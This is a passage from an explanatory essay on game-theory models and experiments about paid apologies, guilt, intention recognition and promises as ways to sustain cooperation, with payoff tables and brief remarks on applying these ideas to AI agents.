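In the full model, a player who has defected can apologise by paying the partner γ, and the agreement then continues unchanged. At this stage, the partner must forgive any player who apologises.

Between two honest players, the size of γ makes no difference on average, because each slips as often as the other and the payments cancel out. Both benefit because the relationship continues after a slip, lasting ten rounds on average instead of 3.7. At α = 0.1, each earns about 8.9 after paying for the arrangement, more than twice what a retaliating proposer earns.

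A paid apology also wastes less than contrition. If Ann slips and pays Ben 1.5, both end that round with 0.5 and earn 1 in the next. Each gets 1.5 over the two rounds, compared with 1 under contrite tit-for-tat, where Ben retaliates in the second round.

The danger comes from fake apologisers, who defect in every round and apologise every time. They never owe the compensation δ, because they never let the agreement end. Compensation therefore gives no protection against them, however large it is, so the apology itself must make cheating unprofitable.

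The conditions on γ follow from the same risk-dominance test as before. Take one round without noise, and first consider fake apologisers who propose agreements themselves. Two honest proposers earn b − c − ε/2 each. An honest proposer who meets a fake one loses c, receives γ and pays half the arrangement cost, which comes to γ − c − ε/2. The fake one earns b − γ − ε/2. (The published article has a plus sign before this γ, but the defector is the one who pays, and the stated result follows only with a minus.) Two fake proposers both defect and their apologies cancel, so each earns −ε/2. Honest proposers are risk-dominant if

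$$(b - c - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}) + (\gamma - c - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}) > (b - \gamma - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}) - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > c.$$

Now consider fake apologisers who only accept agreements. They never pay for the arrangement, so one of them earns b − γ from an honest proposer, who bears the whole ε and earns γ − c − ε. Two of them make no agreement and earn 0. The test becomes

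$$(b - c - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}) + (\gamma - c - \varepsilon) > (b - \gamma) + 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > c + \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon.$$

This is the limit that δ had to pass in the single game, 1.1875 with the standard numbers. That figure charges the whole arrangement cost to a single round, however, and in a lasting agreement the proposer pays it only once. An earlier model by Han, Pereira and colleagues, in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, takes this into account. With ω as the chance of another round, its limit is

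$$\gamma > c + \frac{3\varepsilon(1-\omega)}{4(1-2\alpha)}.$$

When ω is 0.9 and α is 0.1, γ must be above about 1.02, so in a long relationship an apology needs to cost only slightly more than the cooperation the offender withheld.

The table shows what happens on either side of this limit when honest proposers play ten rounds without noise against fake apologisers who accept agreements but never propose them.

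| | γ = 0.2 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer with another proposer | 9.875 | 9.875 |
| Proposer with a fake apologiser | −8.25 | 4.75 |
| Fake apologiser with a proposer | 18 | 5 |
| Fake apologiser with another | 0 | 0 |
| Proposer's average | 0.81 | 7.31 |
| Fake apologiser's average | 9 | 2.5 |

When the apology is small (γ = 0.2), the fake apologiser gains 1.8 in every round and ends with 18, while the proposer loses 0.8 per round. If the same cheat had not apologised, it would have forfeited 4 after the first round, faced retaliation from then on, and ended with −2.

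At γ = 1.5, the fake apologiser still earns 5, so it has a reason to accept the agreement and keep cheating. But it would have earned 10 by cooperating, and its victim comes out ahead too. The limit here is about 1, while Ohtsubo and Watanabe require an apology to cost more than 2, because they ask what would stop an exploiter from apologising at all. In an evolutionary model, cheating only has to earn less than honesty. An apology that costs between 1 and 2 achieves this, though Ben still can't tell from it which kind of partner he has.

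The simulation results match these limits. When γ was at least c, proposers who cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and accepted apologies became the most successful players, and they did best with γ between c and δ. With α at 0.1, cooperation rose well above its level under retaliation. When γ was below c, fake apologisers took over and cooperation fell below its level under retaliation alone, so a population with only apologies like these available would be better off with none.

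Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found the same pattern when players sometimes made mistakes in apologising or forgiving, and when the influence of earnings on imitation was a hundred times weaker or ten times stronger. With γ at 2, apologisers generally did better the longer the relationship lasted, if players could retaliate after a break. When players could not retaliate and mistakes were frequent, the apologisers' share fell again in very long relationships.

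### Why a very large apology fails

Apologies cancel out between honest partners, but a large one causes trouble when some players mean well and never apologise. Such players receive more for an apologetic partner's mistakes than they pay for their own. Suppose γ is 6, Ann is one of these players and Ben always apologises. When Ben makes a mistake, he pays Ann 6 and the agreement continues. When Ann makes one, she pays Ben only the compensation of 4 and the agreement ends.

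If γ is less than δ, this imbalance favours Ben, which helps to explain why apologies between c and δ do best. If γ is greater than δ, it works against him, but he still has an advantage because his agreements with other apologisers survive their mistakes. With α at 0.1 and the standard numbers, apologisers remain risk-dominant over players like Ann until γ reaches about 8.8. In the simulations, which included many other competing strategies, retaliation became the better choice once γ reached about 7.

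The upper limit is therefore much less strict than the lower one. An apology of 5 is larger than ideal but still sustains cooperation, while an apology of 0.5 lets fake apologisers take over.

### What the agreement adds to the apology

An apology that requires a large sacrifice can still fail if offenders have no reason to make it. Han and colleagues tested this in their earlier model by comparing players who apologise under an agreement with players who apologise without one. Both groups gave up γ = 2 for each mistake, and α was 0.05. Under an agreement with ε = 1 and δ = 2.5, the population consisted of apologisers 75 per cent of the time. Without an agreement, it consisted of apologisers only 23 per cent of the time, and of players who defected and never apologised 48 per cent of the time.

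A cheat who refuses to apologise owes compensation, δ, only if there was an agreement. But this comparison probably overstates how much the agreement matters. In the study's payoffs, an unapologetic cheat without an agreement earns about 1.05 per round, roughly what it would earn if it could exploit the same partner every other round. If the partner left for good after the first unexcused defection, the cheat would earn 2 once, while two apologisers would earn nearly 10 each. Compensation is most useful where a cheat can return to the same partner or easily find a new one.

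Han and colleagues also found that the best apology was much larger under an agreement, and that its size grew with the benefit of cooperation. They sum this up as "commitments bring about sincerity". Under an agreement, players have a reason to pay for a large apology, since refusing would end the relationship and they would also have to pay the compensation, δ. Without an agreement, a player who is asked for a large apology can leave without paying compensation.

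Han and colleagues then added tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Proposers who apologised did better than all three at every noise level tested, up to 0.2. When the apologising proposers were removed, defectors took over, so the strategies that repair cooperation through their moves alone could not resist defectors under these conditions.

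### When players set their own terms

In the results so far, every apology has been the same size and has been accepted. In reality, offenders can offer more or less, and victims can refuse. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues therefore let players differ in the size of the apology they offer and the smallest apology they accept. They considered only players who defect when there is no agreement, since these had dominated the earlier results.

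Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly. If everyone offers 1.5 and demands 2, nobody forgives anybody, and every agreement ends at the first mistake even though everyone is willing to offer something. If everyone instead offers 2 and demands 1.5, every agreement survives.

Successful players offered apologies in the same range that had worked when γ was fixed, and those who offered very large ones tended to disappear. Demanding less than c would allow fake apologisers to return, so a forgiving player must also be somewhat strict. When players made more mistakes, apologies determined a larger share of everyone's earnings, so the population settled more strongly on particular values. Apology and forgiveness mattered less when the benefit of cooperation was only slightly above its cost.

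This version assumes that victims can tell how much an apology burdens the offender. That is easy when the offender hands over money. Without a payment, Ben would have to judge the burden from Ann's behaviour or from signs that she feels guilty, since guilt can itself be a burden.

### Free-riders in lasting agreements

In the 2017 study by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, free-riders could help proposers become established among defectors. In repeated games, which the study also covered, proposers hardly ever need this help. An arrangement cost of 0.25 spread over ten rounds is only 0.025 per round, so a refused offer is a minor loss and proposers can hold off defectors on their own.

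In repeated games, free-riders mostly harm cooperation. They no longer form a stable mixture with proposers, and they make pure defectors more successful. Cooperation increased when the researchers removed every player who accepted agreements without proposing any, except when mistakes were frequent and proposers paid in advance. In that case, even without these players, the population was equally likely to end with pure defectors or with cooperating proposers.

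The study also found that apologising strategies spread once there was any noise, and that the amount of noise made little difference. When γ was below about c, cheats took over, as they had in the 2015 study, but this time nearly all of them accepted agreements and never proposed them. Judging by the payoffs, this is probably because both kinds of cheat exploit the same apology, but those who wait for someone else's proposal avoid the arrangement cost.

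This makes cheap apologies a particular problem for whoever sets up an agreement, because that player pays for the relationship the cheat then exploits. When an agreement is short and nobody can tell beforehand who will join, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues recommend admitting players who accept agreements but don't propose them. For longer agreements, asking both sides to pay towards the arrangement should help, but it can't replace a sufficiently costly apology. A cheat who pays half of ε would still earn nearly 18 over ten rounds when γ is 0.2.

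The same researchers have applied these results to software that acts on people's behalf. In *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*, Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016) point out that simple agents bound by agreements would do best by retaliating after every violation, and that their users would constantly have to settle disputes. Apology and forgiveness could let the agents do this themselves.

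They leave open what an autonomous agent could lose by apologising or by breaking an agreement. They mention that its user might think less of it, which could reduce trust and make the system less viable for other users. In the model, however, γ works because it lowers the earnings that determine which strategies others copy. A user's lower opinion would have a similar effect only if it led someone to retrain the agent, restrict it or stop using it.

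## Recognising intentions and displaying guilt

Ann would not need to arrange an agreement if she already knew that Ben meant to cooperate. Friends rarely sign contracts with each other, and asking for one can suggest distrust. But Ann can misjudge Ben's intentions, and he may want her to. This section looks at what she can learn from predicting his behaviour and from the signals he gives, including signs of guilt.

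### Asking for a commitment only when unsure

*Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* adds a new kind of player to the model of agreements with compensation. Before a single donation game, this player predicts whether the partner will cooperate. Each prediction has a confidence x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and is right with probability rx. The number r measures how well confidence matches accuracy. At r = 1, a player who is 70 per cent confident is right 70 per cent of the time.

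What the player does next depends on a threshold, θ.

1. If x is above θ, the player acts on the prediction. It cooperates if it expects cooperation and defects if it expects defection.
2. If x is below θ, the player proposes a commitment on the usual terms.

When r = 1, the player acts on a correct prediction in (1 − θ²)/2 of its encounters and on a wrong one in (1 − θ)²/2. The last column below shows what a defector earns on average from this player when b = 2.

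| θ | Proposes a commitment | Acts on a correct prediction | Acts on a wrong prediction | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.28 | 28% | 46% | 26% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Raising θ from 0 to 0.5 removes three quarters of the defector's gain, because most of the predictions the player stops using are bad. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 removes almost nothing more, and the player loses payoff on arrangements it did not need. An intermediate threshold therefore does best. In the study's simulations, which used b = 4 and c = 1, free-riders took over when θ was low, and the predicting players became less common again when θ was very high.

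The model probably underestimates how well low thresholds work. With only two moves, a prediction that is right 20 per cent of the time is worse than a coin toss, and a sensible player would do the opposite of what it suggested. When the researchers gave the player a better method of prediction, the player did quite well without proposing any commitments.

Predicting a co-player's intentions before proposing a commitment increased cooperation most when commitments were expensive to arrange or carried little compensation for breaking them. Under these conditions, free-riders or fake committers beat players who always propose. A player who often relies on predictions pays the arrangement cost ε less often, offers free-riders fewer of the deals they wait for, and gives fake committers fewer agreements to break. In one example with θ at 0.28, free-riders displaced the players who always proposed,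 and players who predicted first then displaced the free-riders.

However, free-riders beat even the predicting players if ε was too high or r too low. The best threshold fell as r or ε rose, since it makes sense to take more risks with predictions when they are more accurate or when the alternative reduces payoffs more. The threshold hardly depended on δ.

*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021) reviews related models in which the same players meet repeatedly. Players who could recognise intentions did better than those using tit-for-tat, even when recognising intentions reduced their payoff. But the review concludes that formal agreements may still be necessary where nobody can judge intentions precisely enough.

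Recognising intentions can also partly replace an apology, because if Ben can see that Ann defected by accident, she has less to explain. The 2015 study describes an experiment in which people punished a partner strongly for a clearly deliberate defection, and weakly or not at all for an accidental one.

Most of what Ann knows about Ben's intentions will come from his past behaviour, and checking that behaviour takes effort. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes strategies in which a player checks every move until there have been enough rounds of mutual cooperation, then checks only occasionally. These strategies can beat tit-for-tat when checking takes a lot of effort. Han expects people to use them more with AI agents than with one another, because what an agent has done is often harder to see. Summer Yue did something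 similar when she let OpenClaw into her real inbox after weeks of good work on a test inbox. Her experience also shows the risk, since the test inbox was much smaller and past behaviour is a poor guide when conditions change.

### Emotions as commitments

So far Ben has done nothing to help Ann read him, but an honest Ben would want to, since he gains if she trusts him. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Robert Frank (1987) observed that a blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but that a reputation for blushing can be a great advantage in situations that require trust.

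Suppose Ann and Ben play the donation game once, and Ben would feel so guilty about cheating that it would be like losing 1.5. If Ann cooperates, Ben earns 1 by cooperating, while defecting would earn him 2, which guilt would reduce to 0.5. He therefore cooperates. If Ann can see that he is prone to guilt, she agrees to play and both earn 1. If Ben felt no guilt, she would refuse and both would earn 0. Ben thus earns 1 more because he is prone to guilt, even though he never has to feel it. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* that Frank went on to treat emotions in general as commitments of this kind.

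The signal works only if Ann can tell Ben apart from someone who merely looks trustworthy. Say she recognises every honest partner, but a cheat also passes as honest with probability p. An honest partner earns 1 and a cheat earns 2p on average, so the signal can still work if some cheats pass as honest, but cheating earns more once p is above one half.

Guilt may be easier to fake than a blush. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) note in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* that guilt, unlike some emotions, has no standard facial expression or posture, but that people still give signs of guilt some weight when deciding whether to forgive.

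### Secret handshakes

A signal can work for a while even if it requires no sacrifice and has no emotion behind it, as long as people who would exploit it don't know it. In secret handshake models, players use a private signal to decide whom to cooperate with. Rosenstock and O'Connor trace this idea to a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson.

In a population of defectors, every player earns 0. If a few players start to make a certain gesture and cooperate only with others who make it, they earn 0 from defectors and 1 from one another, so their strategy spreads. With the standard numbers and the imitation rule used for the commitment model, the strategy spreads from a single player to a whole population of 100 about 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a strategy with no advantage.

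Then one player makes the gesture but defects. This copycat earns 2 from each player who trusts the gesture, while those players earn 1 from one another and lose 1 when they meet the copycat. The copycat's strategy takes over the population nearly 10 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators. Once everyone makes the gesture and defects, players can't use it to identify cooperators. Cooperation can start again with a new gesture, but it lasts only until a defector copies that one.

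A signal of this kind that requires no sacrifice from the sender works only if it is hard to copy. This is a serious weakness when the sender is a machine and the signal is text, which a machine can easily copy.

### Guilty apologies that are hard to fake

An apology can help people who both apologise and forgive to recognise each other. Rosenstock and O'Connor studied how much it helps if the apology is also hard to fake. They used the payoffs of the standard donation game with 1 added to each, which changes none of the comparisons below.

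The guilt-prone players cooperate until a partner defects, and then defect for the rest of the relationship unless the partner apologises convincingly. They also apologise for their own mistakes. Fakers defect in every round and apologise every time, but each fake apology convinces the partner only with probability p. Apologising lowers a player's payoff, at first by the same amount for both types.

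A rough calculation shows that apologies need not cost much if they are hard to fake. If relationships last 20 rounds on average and nobody makes mistakes, two guilt-prone players earn 20 each under the standard payoffs. A faker who always convinces its partner earns 2 per round, minus the cost of the apology, so the apology must cost more than 1 to make faking worse than honesty, the same limit as for the paid apologies in the last section. If the partner sees through one fake apology in 20 and defects from then on, a cost just above 0.05 is enough. If the partner sees through one in ten, the faker earns only about 14 even when apologies are free.

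This calculation shows only whether a few fakers could invade a population of guilt-prone players. Guilt-prone players have more difficulty becoming common in the first place, because a population of defectors is also stable. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting mixtures, with mistakes in one action in a hundred. When fakers succeeded 95 per cent of the time, guilt-prone players took over most often if apologising reduced a player's payoff by 0.4. When fakers succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the reduction that most helped guilt-prone players take over was 0.2. At lower success rates, any reduction made guilt less likely to spread, because it also lowered guilt-prone players' payoffs and was no longer needed to keep fakers out.

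Guilt did even better when fakers had to sacrifice more than honest apologisers. That could happen if people demand more from someone whose remorse they doubt. So partners who are fairly good at reading emotions don't need to demand large sacrifices from everyone, but partners who can't read them at all have to rely on sacrifices alone.

The strategy succeeds only if the same players both apologise and forgive, but these are separate habits, and the model does not explain how they came to occur together.

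### Guilt as a cost to oneself

*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) models guilt as a penalty, g, that a player imposes on itself. Unlike an apology payment, g is lost rather than transferred to the partner.

In the basic version, a guilty player defects in the first round, loses g from its payoff, and cooperates in every later round. Pereira and colleagues compared two kinds of guilt. A player with the first kind feels guilty about defecting whatever its partner does. A player with the second kind, which later work calls social guilt, feels guilty only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt. Otherwise it keeps defecting and doesn't lose g. The totals for ten rounds, with b = 2, c = 1 and g = 1.1, are as follows.

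| | Guilt regardless of the partner | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty player with another | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Guilty player with a defector | −10.1 | 0 |
| Defector with a guilty player | 18 | 0 |
| Defector with another | 0 | 0 |
| Guilty player's average | −1.1 | 3.95 |
| Defector's average | 9 | 0 |

A player whose guilt ignores the partner starts cooperating after one round, and a defector then exploits it for the other nine. No value of the guilt penalty g prevents this, and in the simulations defectors always took over. A player with social guilt loses nothing to a defector and still cooperates with players of its own type. It is risk-dominant over defectors as long as two guilty players still gain overall after the penalty, which here means g is below 9.

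There is also a lower limit, because of players who show guilt after every defection but never change. Against a socially guilty player, such a false penitent earns 18 − 10g over ten rounds, and against its own kind −10g. The socially guilty player earns −9 − g against it, and 9 − g against its own kind. Comparing the two sums gives g > 1. For a game of R rounds, the two limits together are

$$c < g < (R-1)(b-c).$$

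The lower limit is the same as for paid apologies, although here the partner receives nothing. Keeping out players who fake guilt depends on the guilty player actually losing g each time.

In the simulations, socially guilty players were the most common type over a much narrower range of g than the formula suggests, about 1 to 1.5 when b was 2 and about 1 to 5 when b was 4. This is probably because they also compete with unconditional cooperators, who never defect and so never incur the penalty g. Unconditional cooperators are risk-dominant over socially guilty players once g is above 1, and as they spread, defectors can exploit them. The best penalty is therefore only slightly larger than the cost of cooperating.

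Pereira and colleagues also let players commit several offences before feeling guilty. Each extra offence a player can commit without guilt delays cooperation by a round and lowers the upper limit on g by b − c. With ten rounds and three such offences, g has to be below 6 instead of 9.

These models assume that everyone sees each defection and knows whether the partner feels guilty. If players can conceal what they did, guilt competes with hiding. *The evolution of shame and guilt* (Shen, 2018) tested ten strategies in a model of group-living creatures that exchange favours. A strategy of hiding after wrongdoing, which Shen associates with shame, beat the others in more than half of the parameter combinations.

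The models also leave out mistakes. The guilty player's first defection is part of its strategy, so the results are about players who reform and don't show whether guilt would help Ann and Ben recover from a mistake.

### What it costs to watch for guilt, and who meets whom

Social guilt requires a player to find out what its partner feels. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, gave this a cost, s, and let both kinds of guilt compete in the same population. In their payoffs, a socially guilty player pays s once with a partner like itself but in every round with a defector, whom it has to keep watching. Over ten rounds with the standard numbers, it is risk-dominant over defectors if

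$$g + 11s < 9.$$

With g at 1.1, watching can cost at most about 0.72.

Players whose guilt ignores the partner avoid the cost s, so even when s is small they do better than socially guilty players when the two compete directly. Defectors then exploit the players who ignore their partner and take over, and socially guilty players can displace the defectors in turn. When everyone could meet everyone, social guilt lasted only if s was small and g was close to c, and guilt that ignored the partner did not last at all.

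Most people deal repeatedly with a few others, so Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed their simulated agents on networks, where agents played with and copied only their neighbours. One network was a grid of 900 agents, each with four neighbours. With b at 2 and s at 0 or 0.1, socially guilty agents were the most common type for values of g from about 1 to 8, a far wider range than before. With b at 4, unconditional cooperators often did best, but socially guilty agents did best when g was high.

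The other network had 1,000 agents and was scale-free, meaning that a few agents had very many connections and most had few. When b was 2, results were similar to those on the grid. When b was 4, agents cooperated more than on the grid, and guilt that ignored the partner became common even though defectors can easily exploit it.

Clustering explains much of this. Suppose a block of agents whose guilt does not depend on the partner meets a block of defectors along a straight edge on the grid. Each guilty agent on the edge has three neighbours of its own kind and one defector. With g at 1.1 and b at 2, it earns 13.6, while the defector next to it exploits one neighbour and earns 18. With b at 4, the guilty agent earns 67.6 and the defector 36. The defector is then more likely to copy the guilty agent than the other way round, and the guilty block can grow. If everyone met everyone, the defector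 could exploit every guilty agent.

The case for giving AI agents something like guilt is therefore stronger when they deal mostly with a stable set of partners who respond in kind. But every agent in these simulations followed one of six fixed strategies, and none was a person or a language model. People tend to feel less guilt towards machines than towards one another, so an agent with social guilt might keep defecting while it waits for a sign of guilt that its human partner never gives. The simulations also show only whether guilt can spread once some agents have it, as Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* points out, and not how it would first arise.

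Another difficulty is that the simulated agents lost points when they felt guilty, and their partners could find this out. Rosenstock, whom Science News asked about the study, questioned what an AI system could verifiably lose, apart from money.

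## What promises and apologies do between people

In the models, a free promise before a single encounter gives no reason to trust the person making it, because a cheat would make it too. Experimenters can test this by letting people write to each other before they play an anonymous game once for money. The messages usually raise cooperation a good deal, but researchers still disagree about why, and about whether promises have much to do with it.

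### A promise before a single game

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a trust game in which Ann first decides whether to deal with Ben. If she stays out, each gets $5. If she goes in, Ben can keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or he can take $10 and roll a die that pays her $12 unless it shows a 1. Rolling is the cooperative choice, and it earns Ann $10 on average. If Ann gets nothing, she can't tell whether Ben kept the $14 or rolled a 1. If both care only about money, Ben would keep the $14, so Ann foresees this and stays out, whatever Ben writes to her beforehand.

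At the University of California, Santa Barbara, 460 people played this game once each. In some sessions, people in Ben's role could first send their partner any message they liked. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which each player got $7 if Ann stayed out, to test whether messages still helped when she had less to gain from trusting.

| | No messages | Ben can write to Ann |
|---|---|---|
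| Ann goes in ($5 for staying out) | 56% | 74% |
| Ben rolls ($5 for staying out) | 44% | 67% |
| Ann goes in ($7 for staying out) | 23% | 47% |
| Ben rolls ($7 for staying out) | 25% | 49% |

In the $5 version without messages, Ann would have earned about $4.40 on average by going in, so she would have done slightly better to stay out. With messages from her partner, she would have earned about $6.70. Messages helped only when they came from the person who could later cheat. When people in Ann's role wrote the messages instead, only 39 per cent of their partners rolled.

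Charness and Dufwenberg then sorted Ben's messages by whether they stated an intention to roll. Of the 48 people who promised, 79 per cent rolled, compared with 33 per cent of the 43 who did not. Those rates may not carry over to other games, but we can use them to roughly estimate how useful a promise would be in the standard donation game, where Ann gains 1 from a partner who cooperates and loses 1 to one who cheats. At those rates, she would earn 0.58 on average by cooperating with people who promise and lose 0.34 by cooperating with people who don't.

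A purely selfish player would always promise. In the $5 version, 92 per cent of partners went in after a promise and 50 per cent without one, so someone who meant to keep the $14 could expect about $13.25 after promising and $9.50 otherwise. Yet 29 of the 39 people who had a chance to write and then chose not to roll had made no promise, even though a false one would have cost them nothing and raised their expected earnings. Some of them may not have thought of it.

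### Guilt and the wish to keep one's word

Fear for one's reputation does not explain these results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, in which even the experimenters could not link people to their choices. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Charness and Dufwenberg's own explanation is guilt, in a specific sense. Ben feels guilty when he gives Ann less than he believes she expects. Let τ be the probability that, in Ben's opinion, Ann assigns to his rolling. She then expects 10τ dollars from him, and if he keeps the money he lets her down by that amount. With k for his sensitivity to guilt, he rolls if

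$$14 - 10k\tau < 10, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k\tau > 0.4.$$

A promise can change Ben's behaviour by raising τ. In the $5 version, people in his role put τ at 46 per cent on average without messages and 64 per cent with them. Someone with k = 0.7 would value keeping the money at $10.78 without messages and $9.52 with them, so the messages would be enough to make him roll. In every version of the experiment, people who rolled believed their partners expected more of them.

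*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) offers another explanation for the correlation between cooperating and believing that others expect it. People who intend to cooperate may assume that others can predict it. Promises might then increase cooperation directly, because people dislike breaking their word whatever anyone expects.

To separate the two explanations, Vanberg had 192 students in Jena play eight rounds, each with a new partner. In each round, two students exchanged short messages before the computer picked one of them to choose between keeping 14 euros and taking 10 while rolling a die for the other. In their messages, most promised to roll. In half the pairs, the computer also replaced the other student with someone from a different pair. The student choosing knew about the switch and could read the messages the new partner had received earlier. The new partner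 did not know about the switch, and so expected as much as before.

Vanberg tested whether people keep promises to avoid disappointing others or because they care about their own word. Some people who had promised to "roll", the cooperative choice, were switched to a new partner who had received someone else's promise. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, they should treat both partners alike. People who had promised rolled 73 per cent of the time for their original partner but 54 per cent for a new one, as expected if they care about their own word.

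*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) used the same switch in the original trust game, where only Ben can write a message. The 226 students in Rome who took part behaved quite differently from the participants in the earlier study.

| Share who rolled | Vanberg | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Promised, same partner | 73% | 74% |
| Promised, new partner with someone else's promise | 54% | 70% |
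| Promised, new partner without a promise | 52% | 59% |
| Did not promise, same partner | 52% | 29% |
| Did not promise, new partner with someone else's promise | 54% | 31% |
| Did not promise, new partner without a promise | 56% | 39% |

In Rome, people who had made a promise were about as willing to keep a stranger's promise as their own, and less willing to roll for someone who had received none, which supports guilt as the explanation. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the Jena students had something more like an informal agreement, because both wrote messages before either knew who would get to choose, and each could promise in return for the other's promise. People may feel bound by such an agreement whatever the other person expects, while a one-sided promise works through the expectations it raises. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups of students may also differ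 culturally.

The last row of the table shows that in Rome, people who had promised rolled 59 per cent of the time for new partners who had received no promise, compared with 39 per cent for people who had not promised. Neither a promise to the current partner nor that partner's expectations can explain the gap. The people who chose to promise may just have been more cooperative. There was no such gap in Jena, perhaps because nearly four in five messages there contained a promise, so a promise was a weak sign of how cooperative the writer was.

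Guilt and the wish to keep one's word can also reinforce each other. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, asked people to judge written scenarios that varied expectations and promises separately. People were more motivated to meet an expectation if a promise had created it.

### Promises may reveal cooperators more than they create them

In *Promises as Commitments* (2012), Ismayilov and Potters tested whether a promise binds the person who makes it even if nobody receives it. They had 216 students at Tilburg University play the trust game once. Every trustee wrote a message, and a random draw then decided whether their partner received it or a blank sheet. Both players knew the outcome of the draw before they made their choices.

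| Share who rolled | Promised | Did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Message delivered | 59% | 45% |
| Message not delivered | 39% | 11% |

People who had written a promise that was never delivered chose "Roll", the cooperative option, far more often than people who had not written one. Because the promises were undelivered, they can't have raised anyone's hopes, so Ismayilov and Potters at first took this as evidence that people feel bound by their own word.

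They then ran a further treatment in which people could write to their partners but could not make promises. If promises caused cooperation, cooperation should have fallen, but it did not. The published version, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2016), concludes that promises do not make people trustworthy and that cooperators are more likely to make them.

A promise can help Ann find people who will cooperate even if it doesn't change what anyone does. Suppose that, out of ten people, five will cooperate and five will cheat, whatever they write. Four of the cooperators promise to cooperate, and so does one of the cheats. If Ann picks at random from the people who promised, she has a four in five chance of finding a cooperator. Without promises, she would have to pick from all ten, and her chance would be one in two.

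The 2012 paper contains a good argument about why the cheats don't all promise too. Some people in the experiment seem to have been willing to roll only if their message arrived. They could have written a promise, which would have made their partner more likely to trust them, and then kept the money if the draw prevented delivery. Not promising makes sense only if they would have minded breaking even an undelivered promise. So the conclusion that promises merely reveal cooperators still depends on some people disliking broken promises, because otherwise nothing would stop the cheats from promising too.

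The effect of delivery is harder to explain. People who had promised nothing also rolled much more often when their message was delivered. This held even for those who had left the sheet blank, though there were only 14 of them. Four of the seven whose blank sheet was delivered rolled, compared with none of the seven whose sheet was not. Ismayilov and Potters think any contact may reduce the social distance between two strangers.

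### Words that carry less weight

Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) found in *Broken Promises* that a ready-made promise had little effect, as one would expect if contact matters as much as content. People in Ben's role could send only a bare promise or nothing, rather than write their own message, and behaviour was much the same as when nobody could send anything. A standard sentence takes no thought and looks the same whoever sends it, so it may neither convince the receiver nor make the sender feel bound.

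Receivers look for signs of effort. In *Promises and lies*, outside evaluators read messages and guessed which ones receivers would trust. The evaluators were more inclined to trust longer messages and, other things equal, were 41 per cent more likely to trust a promise than empty talk.

Ismayilov and Potters (2017) note that promises a third party asks for are less effective than those people volunteer. One possible reason is that people feel less guilty about breaking a promise they had to make. Another is that nobody believes such a promise, so breaking it doesn't disappoint anyone.

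A way out can also weaken a promise. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* (2015) reports a trust game in which 54 per cent of trustees cooperated when they could write a message. When they could also exit instead of choosing whether to cooperate, 33 per cent cooperated and 20 per cent exited. The groups had only about 40 people each, but the share who exited nearly matches the fall in cooperation. Some people probably cooperate reluctantly when they have no way out, and exit when they can do so without quite cheating.

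### Why free words can work at all

The theory of cheap talk is wrong mainly about the payoffs in these games. If breaking his promise would feel as bad to Ben as losing 1.5, like the guilt in the earlier example, that feeling lowers his payoff from breaking it. Ann gains by trusting people who promise as long as more than half of them cooperate, so they don't all need to feel this way.

Guilt and a dislike of lying thus discourage cheating and can partly replace the compensation in the models, without needing a court. They protect Ann less, though, because she can't set the size of the penalty. If b were 20 and c were 10, cheating would gain Ben 10, and a feeling worth 1.5 would not stop him. The feeling may also depend on whom he is dealing with, and chat with an AI partner need not arouse it to the same degree.

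Reputation matters when people meet again or others hear about what they did. The single anonymous games are designed to exclude it, so they probably understate how well promises work among colleagues or neighbours. But they may overstate how well promises work when a lot of money is at stake, because players could gain at most a few dollars by lying.

### Talking in groups and over many rounds

Experiments on communication go back to the late 1950s. In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who can communicate cooperates more than about 84 per cent of those who can't do.

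Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46). Someone who talks in person reveals a lot through voice and expression, and has to look at the people they may be about to cheat. Text removes most of this. Communication helped more in larger groups, perhaps because they have more trouble coordinating without it.

Balliet found no significant difference between talking once before a repeated game and talking during it. Whether the timing matters may depend on how well players can see what their partners do. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), people played repeated games in which they saw their partner's moves either accurately or through noisy signals. Chat made players better off in every case, but when signals were noisy, cooperation remained stable only if partners could chat before every round.

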